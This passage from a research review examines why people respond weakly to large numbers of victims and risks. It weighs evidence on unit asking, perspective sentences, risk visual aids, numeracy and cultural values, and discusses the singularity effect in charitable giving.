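Another way to use a unit is to divide a total into a cost or harm per person, instead of building up to the total. Johnson and Finkel (2022), in *Information effects on lay tradeoffs between national regulatory costs and benefits*, tested this in a survey of 356 Americans about a rule that would require collision warnings in all cars. Some participants read that the rule would prolong 100 lives a year, and said how much it could cost the country before they would oppose it. They answered again after reading that $1 billion a year is about $3 for every American,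 or slightly less than an extra cent on each gallon of petrol, and seeing comparisons with other ways of saving lives, such as heart transplants.

The average value placed on prolonging one life rose from $4.5 million to $13.8 million. But the median hardly moved, from about $224,000 to $228,000, so the increase came from people with higher answers. The samples were also small, because Johnson and Finkel excluded inattentive people, implausible answers and the extremes of what remained. That left 33 people before the information and 50 after it, out of more than 160 each time. People received all the information together, so the survey can't show how much of the change came from the cost per person.

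Even a reliable increase wouldn't show greater sensitivity to the number of lives, which was 100 both times. Stating the cost as $3 per person makes it easier to accept, whatever the benefit. Dividing the harm makes the rule harder to justify, because 100 deaths a year in a country of about 330 million people is a risk of roughly one in 3 million per person, which sounds negligible. Johnson and Finkel made the benefit easier to picture in another way, telling people that if they had 1,000 friends and acquaintances, there was a 1 in 43 chance that the rule would prolong the life of at least one of them. Almost any safety rule can look like a bargain or a waste of money, depending on whether someone divides only the cost or only the harm.

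Dividing can also remove the scale entirely. A cost of $5,000 per life saved is the same whether a programme saves ten people or ten thousand, so people who see only that figure can't tell how many lives are saved. Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) found in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* that smaller figures make budgets easier to understand, but that is a separate benefit from giving more weight to larger harms.

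### Choosing the individual

Unit asking can also backfire if the individual in the first question doesn't belong to the group in the second. *Potential and pitfalls* describes three studies with 3,442 Americans, who imagined setting policy for an international aid organisation. They considered projects to treat people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for schistosomiasis, an infectious disease, and rated each project from 0 to 100 on its importance, its priority and how much it deserved funding.

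In the first two studies, some participants first rated a project for one patient (three in one condition) in one village, then a separate project for a group in another village. Others rated the group project without rating a smaller one first. The third study added the usual form of unit asking, in which people thought first about one of the 20 children in the group. The table gives the average ratings of the group project.

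| Group | No smaller project first | After a separate, smaller project | After one child from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 adults and 1 child | 72 | 67 | Not tested |
| 20 children | 82 | 76 | Not tested |
| 20 adults | 78 | 71 | Not tested |
| 20 children (third study) | 82 | 80 | 87 |

Starting with a separate project lowered the ratings in the first three rows. It made no difference for a mixed group of 20 children and adults, and the gap between 82 and 80 in the third study could be due to chance. Starting with a child from the same group raised the rating to 87.

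Moche and colleagues suggest that people who had already supported one project felt they had done their part, or had less of an imaginary budget left. When the child belongs to the group, the first answer doesn't use up any of that budget, because the amount for the child is part of the amount for the group. But the one person may not always have to belong to the group. The paper also discusses a survey in which Americans first said what the nation should spend to prolong one life, and then what it should spend to prolong 100. The one life wasn't described as part of the 100, but starting with it still raised the answers. Perhaps people saw the one and the 100 as a single group, since they were all Americans.

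The improvement also appeared only in the ratings. When participants stated the highest cost they would accept for each project, starting with a child from the same group had no significant effect. Their answers varied widely, probably because few people know what it costs to treat 20 children for schistosomiasis, and the last two studies gave no typical price as a guide. Unit asking is easier to use for a Christmas present, because people have some idea what one costs.

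A fundraiser should therefore tell donors about the whole group first, then ask about one member of it, and choose something that donors can easily put a price on. Gifts may then rise by two thirds or double. But the extra money will probably be about the same for 10 people as for 100, which makes the technique much less useful to a health ministry comparing programmes.

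## The case for familiar comparisons

Many people don't understand very large numbers even when they look at them properly, though side-by-side comparison and unit asking both assume that they do. In a 2013 study by the psychologist David Landy and colleagues, as Nautilus describes it, people marked the positions of large numbers on a line. About 35 per cent spaced a million, a billion and a trillion evenly, and many treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical. Small risks are also hard to understand. When James Hammitt and John Graham surveyed Americans about risks of death, 32 per cent didn't know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000, according to a paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999).

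Someone who misjudges how large numbers compare can't give a billion deaths a thousand times the weight of a million, however much they care about each life. "People are bad at processing and understanding big numbers," the psychologist Gretchen Chapman said in an article from Carnegie Mellon University. On this view, the remedy is to translate the number into something people can grasp.

This problem differs from low evaluability because a second number wouldn't solve it. A person who thinks a billion is only slightly more than a million would still misjudge two programmes compared side by side.

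### How to build a comparison

A perspective sentence is a short sentence that restates an unfamiliar number through a ratio, a rank or a change of unit. The best-known example uses a ratio to restate the 300 million firearms that Americans own as about one for every person in the United States. The Marketing Society's *The power of context* quotes two more from the same research. One restates the million people left homeless by a storm in Honduras as about 12 per cent of the population. The other changes the unit, restating a minimum flying height of 400 feet as the height of a 40-storey building. A rank, such as "the third-deadliest earthquake of the century", places a number in an order but doesn't show how far it is from the others.

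These examples come from Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*. They took quotations containing numbers from the *New York Times*, recruited people online to write comparisons from templates, and had participants rate how helpful the comparisons were. The firearms sentence was rated most helpful for its quotation. In three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 people, those who saw perspective sentences were substantially better at recalling numbers they had read, estimating numbers they hadn't, and spotting numbers the researchers had altered.

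The gain in recall may come partly from having two ways to reach the answer. A reader who forgets the figure of 300 million but remembers "one gun each" can work it out from the population. Recovering the figure and noticing a wrong number in a newspaper are both useful, but a reader can do both without caring any more or less about guns.

A comparison also depends on people knowing the thing it refers to. An article from Microsoft, whose researchers did much of this work, raises the question of whether Pakistan's area of 307,373 square miles is better described as "twice the size of California" or "five times larger than Georgia". Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*, measured how well people could estimate the areas and populations of US states, and used the results to rank possible comparisons for other countries. People estimated the areas of Texas and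 California well. They were worse at other states, as the title of Decision Science News' *You probably underestimate the populations of Eastern states* (2018) suggests. The same post compares Israel to New Jersey in area and population, which will mislead anyone who underestimates New Jersey.

Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, found that the comparisons Riederer and colleagues chose still helped people's comprehension up to six weeks later. Hullman, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-expression Strategies*, helped readers by comparing measurements to household objects, such as 28 pounds to the weight of a microwave. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, found that rounding a number improves approximate recall and estimates.

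### Choosing a comparison automatically

Writing a good comparison for every number in the news would take a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. *How Much is 131 Million Dollars?* (Chaganty and Liang, 2016) presents a system that builds comparisons by multiplying familiar amounts together. The system described $131 million as about "the cost to employ everyone in Texas over a lunch period". Users most often complained that the comparison didn't suit the article.

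Cao and colleagues tested three methods on dollar amounts. The simplest divides every amount by the US population. Another uses a list of familiar objects. For this list, 118 people proposed 145 objects, and 34 remained after other people rated them and checked their prices. The most complex method uses a statistical model to choose from 4,228 amounts, such as company revenues and city budgets. The model favours amounts that are related to the sentence containing the original amount, well known (measured by visits to Wikipedia pages) and easy to multiply.

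Dividing $100 million by the population gives about 30 cents per American, and the list gives the cost of a high-end private jet, whatever the article is about. The model's comparison depends on the article. It is about 0.01 per cent of the military budget in an article on defence cuts and about 4 per cent of all baseball salaries in an article on the Cincinnati Reds.

When participants acted as newspaper editors, the per-person figure did about as well as the model, and both beat the list. Offering all three worked better than any one of them, because people preferred different comparisons in different settings. Microsoft's *Perspectives Engine* describes how the company has since built such comparisons into its search engine and office software.

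An editor's preference doesn't show that readers understood the number better, though. The choice of comparison can also sway readers. Comparing a safety rule's $100 million cost to a private jet makes it sound extravagant, while expressing it as 30 cents per person makes it sound like nothing.

### Familiar numbers or smaller ones

Boyce-Jacino and colleagues tested whether a comparison needs to be familiar. They showed 401 people the costs of eight government programmes under time pressure, then paid them for ranking the programmes accurately from memory. Eight programmes make 28 pairs, so someone guessing would get about 14 in the right order. People who had seen national totals got 17.9 right on average, and people who had seen the cost per person got 19.2.

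The researchers then repeated the test on 399 people with a deliberately strange unit, the "capitol dome". One dome was $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol, so a $1 billion programme cost 50 domes. People who saw domes still did better than people who saw dollars (19.9 pairs against 18.3), even though hardly anyone has a feel for the price of a dome.

The benefit therefore seems to come from making the numbers smaller, whether or not the unit is familiar. Evaluability alone doesn't easily explain it either, because everyone saw all eight programmes and could compare them. But the benefit is modest, at less than two pairs in 28.

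Another of their experiments, with 392 people, found a bigger difference. Some participants rated a national COVID-19 relief package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, while others rated a payment to each person of either $1,200 or $24,000. In both cases, the larger amount was 20 times the smaller. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the larger payment about 36 points more effective than the smaller one, but the larger package only about 10 points more effective. Some of this may be because people can imagine what they would do with $24,000, rather than because of the size of the numbers. A national package also pays for more than cheques to individuals, so the two pairs aren't fully equivalent.

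### Pictures of small risks

Most people can't picture a risk as small as 1 in 10,000, so dividing by the population doesn't help at that scale. Researchers have tried visual aids. A risk ladder is a scale with higher rungs for higher risks, often with everyday dangers marked beside them. A dot array shows the size of the denominator as dots on a sheet.

Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested whether visual aids make the amount people say they would pay depend on the size of the risk reduction. They recruited a national sample of Americans by telephone, mailed most of them a visual aid, and called again to ask what they would pay for a side-impact air bag. The preliminary analysis covered 1,104 completed interviews. Some people read that the air bag would cut their yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000. Others read about a reduction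 half that size, from 2.0 to 1.5 in 10,000.

One group got a ladder with a linear scale, and another got one with a logarithmic scale. Both ladders marked dangers such as dying in a fire (1.5 in 100,000) and described a risk of 1 in 10,000 as one death in every small town. A third group got a sheet of 25,000 dots, with a note that 25,000 days is about the time from birth to age 70. The last group got no visual aid. Hammitt gives the payments in an essay in *Stated Preference*, the Environmental Law Institute's proceedings of a 2000 workshop. The elasticities follow from his ratios.

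| Visual aid | Median payment for the smaller cut | Median payment for the larger cut | Ratio | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $232 | $256 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| Linear ladder | $279 | $383 | 1.37 | 0.46 |
| Logarithmic ladder | $207 | $342 | 1.65 | 0.73 |
| Dots | $159 | $306 | 1.93 | 0.95 |

It is fair to expect people to pay close to twice as much for twice the risk reduction, because a limited budget explains very little of any shortfall. Hammitt gives the example of someone who earns $40,000 a year and would pay about $500 to cut a risk by 1 in 10,000. They would still have about $39,500, so a second cut of the same size would be worth almost as much as the first. He calculates that they should pay at least 1.95 times as much for the double cut. At the same workshop, Richard Carson, the economist who criticised the bird study, objected that this result follows from a textbook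 model and that other models allow lower ratios. He would worry only if people paid no more for the larger cut. Hammitt replied that people might take low ratios as a reason to split one safety measure into several small ones, since each would seem to be worth nearly as much as the whole.

The group with dots came very close to proportional payment, which is rare in this field. But given the standard errors, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.9 with dots and from 0.75 to 1.6 without an aid, and the difference between the two groups just misses the usual threshold for significance. The ladders did somewhat better in the published paper than in the preliminary analysis. The paper reports that payments rose significantly with all three aids, but were consistent with proportionality only with the dots and the logarithmic ladder.

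The dots also seem to have worked largely by lowering what people would pay for the smaller cut, from $232 to $159, since they raised what people would pay for the larger cut by only $50.

Other aids have done less well. In an earlier study, Hammitt and Graham explained each risk as a number of minutes in a year, so that 20 in 100,000 became 105 minutes. Minutes are a familiar unit, but the analogy did not make payments more sensitive to the size of the risk. Krupnick, Alberini and colleagues surveyed 930 people in Hamilton, Ontario, using a grid of 1,000 squares. Respondents practised adding and erasing squares before saying what they would pay to cut their risk of dying over the next ten years by 1 in 1,000 or 5 in 1,000. More people agreed to pay for the larger cut, but payments for it were far from five times as large. The difference between one square and five is easy to see, so a picture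 of the risk is evidently not always enough to make payments proportional to it.

### Restating 100 million deaths

Suppose a pandemic killed 100 million people. The table restates that toll, and one ten times as large, in three ways, based on a world population of 8 billion and a US population of 325 million.

| Restatement | 100 million deaths | 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone alive | 1 person in 80 | 1 person in 8 |
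| Compared with the United States | Just under a third of the population | About three times the population |
| Time to read out one name per second | Just over 3 years | Almost 32 years |

The share of the world's population that the pandemic would kill shows the danger to an average person and how much of humanity would survive. It doesn't show how many people would die, because a town of 8,000 that lost 100 people would have the same death rate. It can also make the pandemic sound mild, since many people would consider a 1 in 80 chance of dying good odds.

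Comparing the toll with the population of the United States shows that enough people would die to make up whole societies. But it may suggest that one country was emptied and the rest of the world was unaffected, when the deaths might be spread across every country. It also relies on readers knowing roughly how many people live in the United States.

Of the three comparisons, only reading out the names treats the dead as individuals. The mathematician Steven Strogatz also uses time to explain the gap between a million seconds (nearly 12 days) and a billion, and told Nautilus that "everybody gets it when you say it like that". But three years of names doesn't show what share of humanity died. That figure might also be hard to judge on its own, because even a million names would take 12 days to read and seem endless.

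All three restatements keep the tenfold difference between the tolls, but only because each row uses the same unit for both. Writers, however, tend to choose a new unit for each number. They might say that one disaster killed as many people as live in a particular city, and that another killed as many as live in a particular country. Both sentences are easy to understand, but the multiplier is about 1 in each, so how well readers grasp the difference in scale depends on how well they know the two populations. A charity that wants people to respond to scale should therefore use the same unit in every appeal, even if a different one would suit some appeals better.

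### Does understanding change concern?

For government spending, better understanding does change people's choices. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues asked 399 people to choose which of two programmes to fund, for eight pairs of programmes. They varied which programme in each pair was cheaper, so that a programme's other attractions couldn't explain the result. People chose the cheaper one 62.9 per cent of the time when they saw national totals and 69.4 per cent when they saw costs per person. In *Too Big to Comprehend?*, Saiewitz and Piercey (2019) found that support for a spending bill was about the same whether it cost $718 million or $718 billion. When they gave the cost as $5.74 or $5,744 per household, support depended on the price.

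In both studies, people presumably wanted to spend less for the same result, and a clearer number let them do so. Translating a death toll will have the same effect only if people already want to do more when more lives are at stake.

*How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* reports a study in which 391 Americans saw how much wealth the richest tenth and everyone else had, either in total or as an average per person. Those who saw averages supported redistribution more, by 0.89 points on a scale from −5 to 5, although they didn't judge the distribution significantly less fair. Better understanding explains only part of this difference, because averages also give a different ratio. If the richest tenth owned 70 per cent of the wealth, their total would be just over twice everyone else's, but their average would be 21 times as high.

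The evidence shows that familiar comparisons help people understand numbers, but not whether they change how people value the lives of strangers. The experiments on perspective sentences measured recall, estimates, error detection and how helpful people found the sentences, but not sympathy or donations. The air bag study measured what people would pay, but for their own safety. Johnson and Finkel's survey on collision warnings comes closest to a test. In that survey, a package of information that included familiar comparisons raised the average value placed on a life but barely changed the median.

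Understanding the numbers may also not be enough. In the Ontario survey, many people would pay nothing to reduce their risk of death, and Maureen Cropper, one of the researchers, said that this was not correlated with misunderstanding the probability questions. When the team asked some of them why, they typically said that the change in risk was too small or that they couldn't afford to pay. Confusion about large numbers also can't explain why donors gave more to one sick child than to eight, because everyone knows how much bigger eight is than one. The bird study used numbers in the thousands, well below the millions and billions that Landy's participants mixed up.

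Understanding can even lower concern. According to *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, giving people numbers can reduce their overestimates of risk. That is good if they were too worried, but it may disappoint campaigners who expect clearer figures to raise alarm.

An easy, direct test would be to show donors an appeal for either 10,000 or 10 million people, with or without a perspective sentence. If donors respond weakly to scale because they don't understand the numbers well, the sentence should increase gifts for the larger group by a greater proportion. An equal proportional increase for both groups would mean that the sentence had only raised giving overall, as unit asking seems to, without making donors more sensitive to scale.

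## Does skill with numbers protect against insensitivity?

If people respond weakly to large numbers because they don't understand them, people who are good with numbers should respond more strongly. That seems to be true when they pay for their own safety. When they give money to strangers, though, they respond mainly to the proportion of those in need that a project will help, rather than the number of people it will help.

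### Measuring skill with numbers

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities and proportions. Researchers usually measure it with a short test. One 15-question test asks, for example, how many people out of 10,000 will probably catch a virus if the chance of infection is 0.0005. The answer is five. A worldwide poll described in *Beyond high income countries* (Bruine de Bruin, 2023) had room for only one numeracy question, which asked whether 10 per cent is bigger than, smaller than or the same as 1 out of 10. Across 37 countries, the share of people who failed this question correlated with average scores on a longer test.

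These tests measure objective skill, which isn't the same as confidence. In *An investigation into procedure (in)variance in the valuation of mortality risk reductions*, Kjær and Nielsen (2016) asked people in a Danish road safety survey to rate their own number skills from 1 to 10, but someone who chooses 9 can still get the virus question wrong.

People also have an intuitive number sense, a rough feeling for how far apart two numbers are that doesn't depend on calculation. *Intuitive numbers guide decisions* (Peters, Slovic and colleagues, 2008) measured it by timing people as they compared numbers. Most people take longer to say which is larger of 8 and 9 than of 2 and 9, and the size of that delay indicates how precisely they perceive the numbers. The paper linked this precision to the decisions people made. Someone could therefore do well on a written test and still have only a vague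 feeling for how much bigger one death toll is than another.

### Paying for one's own safety

The clearest evidence that skill helps comes from 200 Swedish students. In *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, Andersson and Svensson (2007) gave them five minutes to answer 17 questions on probability, logic and arithmetic. One was a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost 110 kronor and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Ninety per cent got it wrong, nearly all of them by answering that the ball costs 10 kronor instead of 5.

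The students then said what they would pay to cut their yearly risk of dying in a bus accident by 4 in 100,000 and by 6 in 100,000. They saw the risks as blacked-out squares on a sheet of 10,000. Among those who had scored 11 or more on the test, 77 per cent offered more for the larger cut, compared with 59 per cent of those who had scored 10 or less. The high scorers' offers were also closer to being proportional to the size of the cut.

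Even so, almost a quarter of the high scorers didn't offer more for the larger cut, although they answered both questions in a row. Only 14 per cent of all the students offered exactly 1.5 times as much. The average ratio, 1.58, was close to 1.5 only because answers that were too high cancelled out answers that were too low.

The pattern is less clear in the students' first answers, given when each had seen only one of the two cuts. In the best-scoring group, students who saw the larger cut offered about twice as much as those who saw the smaller one, although it was only one and a half times as large. This elasticity of about 1.7 is further from proportional than the result for the whole sample, but the groups were small enough for the excess to be chance.

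Motivation could explain some of this, since a student who tries hard on the test may also think harder about bus accidents. Andersson and Svensson doubt it, because the probability questions predicted proportional answers and the arithmetic questions didn't. But their arithmetic score was a crude measure based on only two questions. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* also suggests that good numeracy tests predict sound judgment partly because they reflect people's habit of checking their own thinking. The advantage doesn't always appear, either. According to Andersson and Svensson, an earlier survey by Hammitt and Graham found that people who answered a probability question correctly were no more sensitive to a tenfold difference between risk reductions. People in that survey who felt confident about their payments came close to what theory predicts, but confidence made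 no difference among the Swedish students.

Question order may partly make up for a lack of skill. In a Swedish experiment of the same kind, people responded most to the size of the risk reduction when they considered the smaller reduction first, and ability mattered more when they started with the larger one.

### Giving to strangers

Donations are a harder test, because someone who understands that 5,000 is a lot of people may still not want to give more. Two experiments with 342 people in total (average age about 23) tested how numeracy affects hypothetical donations to starving children in Africa. In the first, 174 people read that the money would help either "one out of 100" children or "one percent out of 100", which mean the same thing. Less numerate people offered 0.59 standard deviations more when they read "one out of 100", while the wording made almost no difference to more numerate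 people (0.06). Numeracy seemed to protect people from being swayed by the format, but the number of children never changed, so this experiment didn't test sensitivity to scale. The difference between the two groups appeared only when the researchers split people into high and low scorers, not when they used the full range of scores.

The second experiment, with 168 people, did vary the number. The money would help either one or five of 100 children in need, with or without photographs. With photographs, people offered less for five children than for one (an elasticity of roughly −0.3), and without them they offered more (roughly 0.4). This pattern was statistically significant among less numerate people but not among more numerate people. However, the difference between the two groups was far from significant, so the experiment does not show that numeracy protected people from the effect.

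The two groups seemed to decide differently. Less numerate people offered more when they had a clearer mental picture of the children. Among more numerate people, the clarity of this picture was almost unrelated to the amount they offered (a correlation of −0.03), while their estimate of how much good the gift would do was strongly related to it (0.59). In this group, a clearer picture went with a lower estimate of the good done. The researchers suggested that these people were thinking about how small a share of the 100 children would get help.

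*Same numbers, different meanings* (Kleber, Dickert and colleagues, 2013) reports three studies that tested this more directly by separating the number of people a donation would help, the number in need, and the proportion of those in need who would be helped. Highly numerate people were willing to give more to projects that helped the greatest proportion. Less numerate people didn't respond to the proportion, but tended to give more as either the number helped or the number in need rose.

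This is nearly the opposite of what the misunderstanding account predicts. Suppose one project treats 90 out of 100 patients and another treats 900 out of 10,000. If this pattern holds, highly numerate donors would lean towards the first project, which helps a tenth as many people. They can tell that 900 is more than 90, but their skill also helps them work out the percentages, 90% and 9%, which they weigh against the number of people helped.

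The less numerate donors' judgment wasn't ideal either. Giving more when more people are in need makes sense if the money will then do more good, but not if the project helps the same 90 people however many need help.

Kjær and Nielsen's road-safety survey is consistent with this. Some people read that a programme would prevent 60, 120 or 180 deaths a year in Denmark, and others read that it would prevent 1, 2 or 3 deaths per 100,000 people, which is nearly the same reduction. People valued the programmes much more when they saw the number of deaths, and the difference was larger among those who rated their own number skills as poor. *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (Peters and Levin, 2008) likewise found that less numerate people reacted more to whether a choice between disease programmes was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. In both studies, skill with numbers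 made people less sensitive to wording, but someone unaffected by wording could still value saving 180 lives about as much as saving 60.

### Differences in values

If understanding isn't the main obstacle, people's values might explain more of the insensitivity. In *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015) studied collectivism, which puts ties and duties to the group ahead of individual goals. In their first study, western Israelis showed the singularity effect, but Bedouin participants, who come from a more collectivist culture, did not. In the second, people with more collectivist values were more likely to give to a group.

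Bedouin and western Israelis differ in much more than their values, so the third study used priming, in which a task brings certain ideas to mind before people decide. After a task that strengthened collectivist values, people gave similar amounts to single victims and to groups, so compassion fade disappeared but scope insensitivity remained. Random assignment makes this better evidence of a causal effect. But Oyserman and Lee's (2008) meta-analysis of experiments that primed individualism or collectivism found only small effects on values, so the result needs a large replication before anyone bases a campaign on it.

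Wang, Tang and Wang (2015), in *Cultural Differences in Donation Decision-Making*, found a larger difference. They asked 208 Chinese and 163 American students how much of an imagined 100 yuan (about $15) or 100 dollars they would give towards medicine for one child or eight children with leukaemia. Some saw the children's names, ages and photographs.

| Students | Children identified? | Average for one child | Average for eight | Elasticity |
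|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Yes | ¥27.41 | ¥58.24 | 0.36 |
| Chinese | No | ¥30.00 | ¥49.63 | 0.24 |
| American | Yes | $35.25 | $36.34 | 0.01 |
| American | No | $20.75 | $30.00 | 0.18 |

The Chinese students offered about twice as much for eight identified children as for one, while the Americans offered almost the same. The Chinese students' sympathy also rose, from 4.07 to 5.86 on a seven-point scale, so feelings don't always weaken as the number of victims grows. Because of the 100-yuan limit, 0.36 is an underestimate if anyone wanted to give eight times as much. But $15 is much easier to give than $100, even hypothetically. Wang and colleagues' explanation in terms of duty and social goals is plausible, but they didn't measure the students' values, so it is an interpretation of a gap between two groups of students.

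Studies of children give another reason to doubt that insensitivity comes from a lack of skill with numbers. In *The development of scope insensitivity in sharing behavior*, Kogut and Slovic (2016) gave children between about four and eight years old something to share. Younger children shared less overall, but gave more to a group than to one child. Older children gave more to a single identified child than to a group, a pattern called the singularity effect, as did children who were better at understanding other people's thoughts. Eight-year-olds are surely better at counting than four-year-olds, so the effect seems to grow alongside number skills.

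### Null results and small samples

Some studies find that numeracy and need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, make no difference. In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, neither trait predicted how much 460 people gave in real donations. But this result doesn't show whether either trait predicts giving more to larger causes.

The experiment with one child or five had too few participants to show whether numeracy protects people. About 28 less numerate people and 14 more numerate people saw each version. With groups that small, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in how the two kinds of people responded to the photographed children only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations. The whole drop from one photographed child to five was about 0.3 standard deviations.

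The insensitivity itself may also be weaker than the early studies suggested. In a close replication of an Israeli experiment, 2,003 Americans gave no more help to a single identified victim than to an unidentified one. If the effect is that weak in some populations, then when a small study finds it in one kind of person but not in another, the difference may just be noise.

Less numerate people may also look insensitive because their answers are more erratic. In *Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments*, patients chose between hypothetical kidney transplants. Those who got all three numeracy questions right chose 63 per cent more consistently than those who got none right. Random errors will sometimes lead people to value the larger of two benefits less, even if they care about the difference. This could explain some of the gap between high and low scorers in the Swedish study.

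Sample size is only part of the explanation, because the tasks also differed. The Swedish students were buying safety for themselves, and anyone who understands the risks has a clear reason to pay more for a larger cut in risk. Kleber's participants were helping other people and had to decide whether the number or the proportion helped should count. Better number skills would help with the first task, but on the second they could lead people to favor either the number or the proportion.

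### One message for everyone

Such differences can make an audience look indifferent to scale when it isn't. Suppose an appeal will help 50 people, and the number in need rises from 100 to 10,000. Half the audience raises its average gift from $20 to $26 because the need is greater. The other half cuts its average gift from $20 to $14 because the share of people helped has fallen from 50% to 0.5%. The average across the whole audience stays at $20, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that nobody had noticed the change.

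A charity writing to both groups can make the proportion it helps look larger by choosing a smaller population, so that "900 out of 10,000 people in the district" becomes "all 900 people in three villages". Kleber's findings suggest this should raise gifts from highly numerate donors, but it teaches them nothing about scale, and a larger project that reaches a smaller share of the people in need will still be at a disadvantage. It seems better to state how many people a project will help, and mention the proportion only where it affects how much good the money does. Plain counts helped less numerate people in the first donation experiment and did not harm more numerate people. Perspective sentences may also help people who struggle with large numbers, but they will do little for someone who understands the number and cares more about the percentage.

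To settle the question, a study would have to vary the number helped and the proportion separately. Each donor could read about a project that helps 10 people out of 20, 10 out of 100, 1,000 out of 2,000 or 1,000 out of 10,000, and then decide how much real money to give. Beforehand, donors would take a full numeracy test, rate their own confidence with numbers, do a timed comparison task and answer questions about their values. Researchers would then check whether gifts rise more steeply between 10 and 1,000 people helped among more numerate donors. If gifts vary as much as they did in the experiments on starving children, about 1,500 people would be enough to detect a difference in elasticity of 0.1 between equal-sized groups of more and less numerate donors. Most research on numeracy and decisions is correlational, so a second stage should teach a random half of the participants to work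 with proportions and large numbers before they see the appeal. The training should make gifts depend more on the number of people helped if donors are insensitive to it because they misunderstand the numbers, but it may make donors care more about the percentage instead if Kleber and colleagues are right.

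## The case for presenting many victims as one group

Eight sick children sometimes attract less help than one, which confusion about numbers can't explain. The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks this happens because people help when they feel something for those in need, and feeling responds most strongly to a single person. If he is right, a charity might raise more by presenting many victims as one group, such as a family.

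### Attention, images and feeling

In Slovic's model, attention and mental imagery together produce feeling, which leads people to help. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) explain in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that people find it easier to attend to one person and picture that person's situation than to do the same for several people or a statistic. Some direct evidence supports the role of attention. In experiments by Dickert and Slovic that Västfjäll and colleagues describe, people felt more sympathy for a child while looking at the child than when judging from memory, and less sympathy when other children were also in view.

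People also expect more consistency from one person's character than from a group's, so when they form an impression of one person, they work harder to fit the details together, judge faster and remember more. *The "Identified Victim" Effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) cites a study by Redelmeier and Tversky as a sign that this affects decisions. Doctors in the study were more likely to order an extra test when they considered an individual patient than when they considered a group of patients.

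If this is right, a group could arouse as much feeling as one person, provided that people saw it as a single thing.

### One child against two or eight

Kogut and Ritov tested how much donors need to know about a child before the singularity effect appears. They gave 247 students the earlier appeal for an expensive drug, for either one sick child or eight, and varied the details given about the children. The table gives the average hypothetical gift in shekels.

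| What the students learned | One child | Eight children | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 47.17 | 44.11 | −0.03 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 | 0.28 |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 | −0.24 |
| Age, name and photograph | 83.90 | 43.48 | −0.32 |

The details made almost no difference to gifts for the eight children. For one child, students offered significantly more with a photograph than with no details. The averages for one child vary a lot, and the apparent drop when students learned only the child's age could be due to chance.

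In a second experiment, 112 students also rated their feelings on a seven-point scale. A single child with a photograph distressed them more than eight children did (5.3 against 4.4), and students who felt more distress tended to offer more. In a third experiment, with 78 students and real money, the single child again received more, an average of 6.37 shekels against 3.22 for the eight. The total cost was again the same for one child as for eight, but the single child had also attracted more money in the earlier test, where the cost per child was equal.

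Västfjäll and colleagues looked for where the decline begins. They asked 208 Swedish students how much they would give to help Rokia, a seven-year-old girl, Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or both. Students offered 37.7 kronor on average for one child and 26.3 for the two together. Another 168 students could give real money from the 70 kronor they had just earned. They gave an average of 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for both, a smaller difference that is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

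In their next study, 107 students saw one, two and eight children in turn, while sensors recorded activity in the cheek muscles used for smiling. Average gifts fell from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight, an elasticity of about −0.08 from one child to eight. Muscle activity also fell, and students with more of it tended to give more. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that people give less because they lose positive feeling. But nearly all of the drop in muscle activity came between one child and two, while more than half of the drop in gifts came between two and eight.

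The two teams also disagree about which feelings predict giving. Kogut and Ritov found that distress did but sympathy didn't, whereas Västfjäll and colleagues found that positive feeling did but negative feeling didn't.

The effect also occurs with animals. In *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors*, Pimentel and Kalyanaraman (2022) sent 60 people into a virtual turtle hospital with either one injured turtle or seven. Afterwards, those who met one turtle gave an average of $2.90 of their $5 payment to a real turtle hospital, while those who met seven gave $1.86.

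Västfjäll and colleagues also tested possible deaths, with less convincing results. They asked 559 American students to choose between two plans for a chemical leak. One plan would kill either 40 or 60 people, with equal chances. The other would kill either 150 people or none, and about half the students chose it. When its better outcome was the death of one named engineer instead of no deaths, only 34 per cent chose it. Many students explained that they had liked the chance of no deaths, which any death would have removed, named or not, so the drop may not reflect special concern for a single named person. When the better outcome was the death of three named engineers, 40 per cent chose the plan, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

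### Larger samples, smaller effects

Researchers have had trouble finding the singularity effect in larger studies. Hart and colleagues showed 924 Americans an appeal for poor single mothers in either the United States or Kenya. It described one woman, five women, millions of women, or millions with one woman as an example. The number of women did not significantly affect participants' feelings, their support for government aid, or how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. However, even the single woman had children to feed, so no participant read about one person alone. A second study, with 1,085 participants, compared one starving girl with girls across Kenya and also found no difference.

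The replication mentioned earlier, with 2,003 Americans, repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment. The 1,835 people who remained after exclusions imagined having $5 to give. They offered about as much to one child as to eight, and names and photographs made no significant difference, alone or in combination with the number of children. Distress and sympathy didn't differ between conditions either. The $5 limit may have hidden some of the effect, because the average was already about $3 and many people offered the full amount. Kogut and Ritov had let students name any sum.

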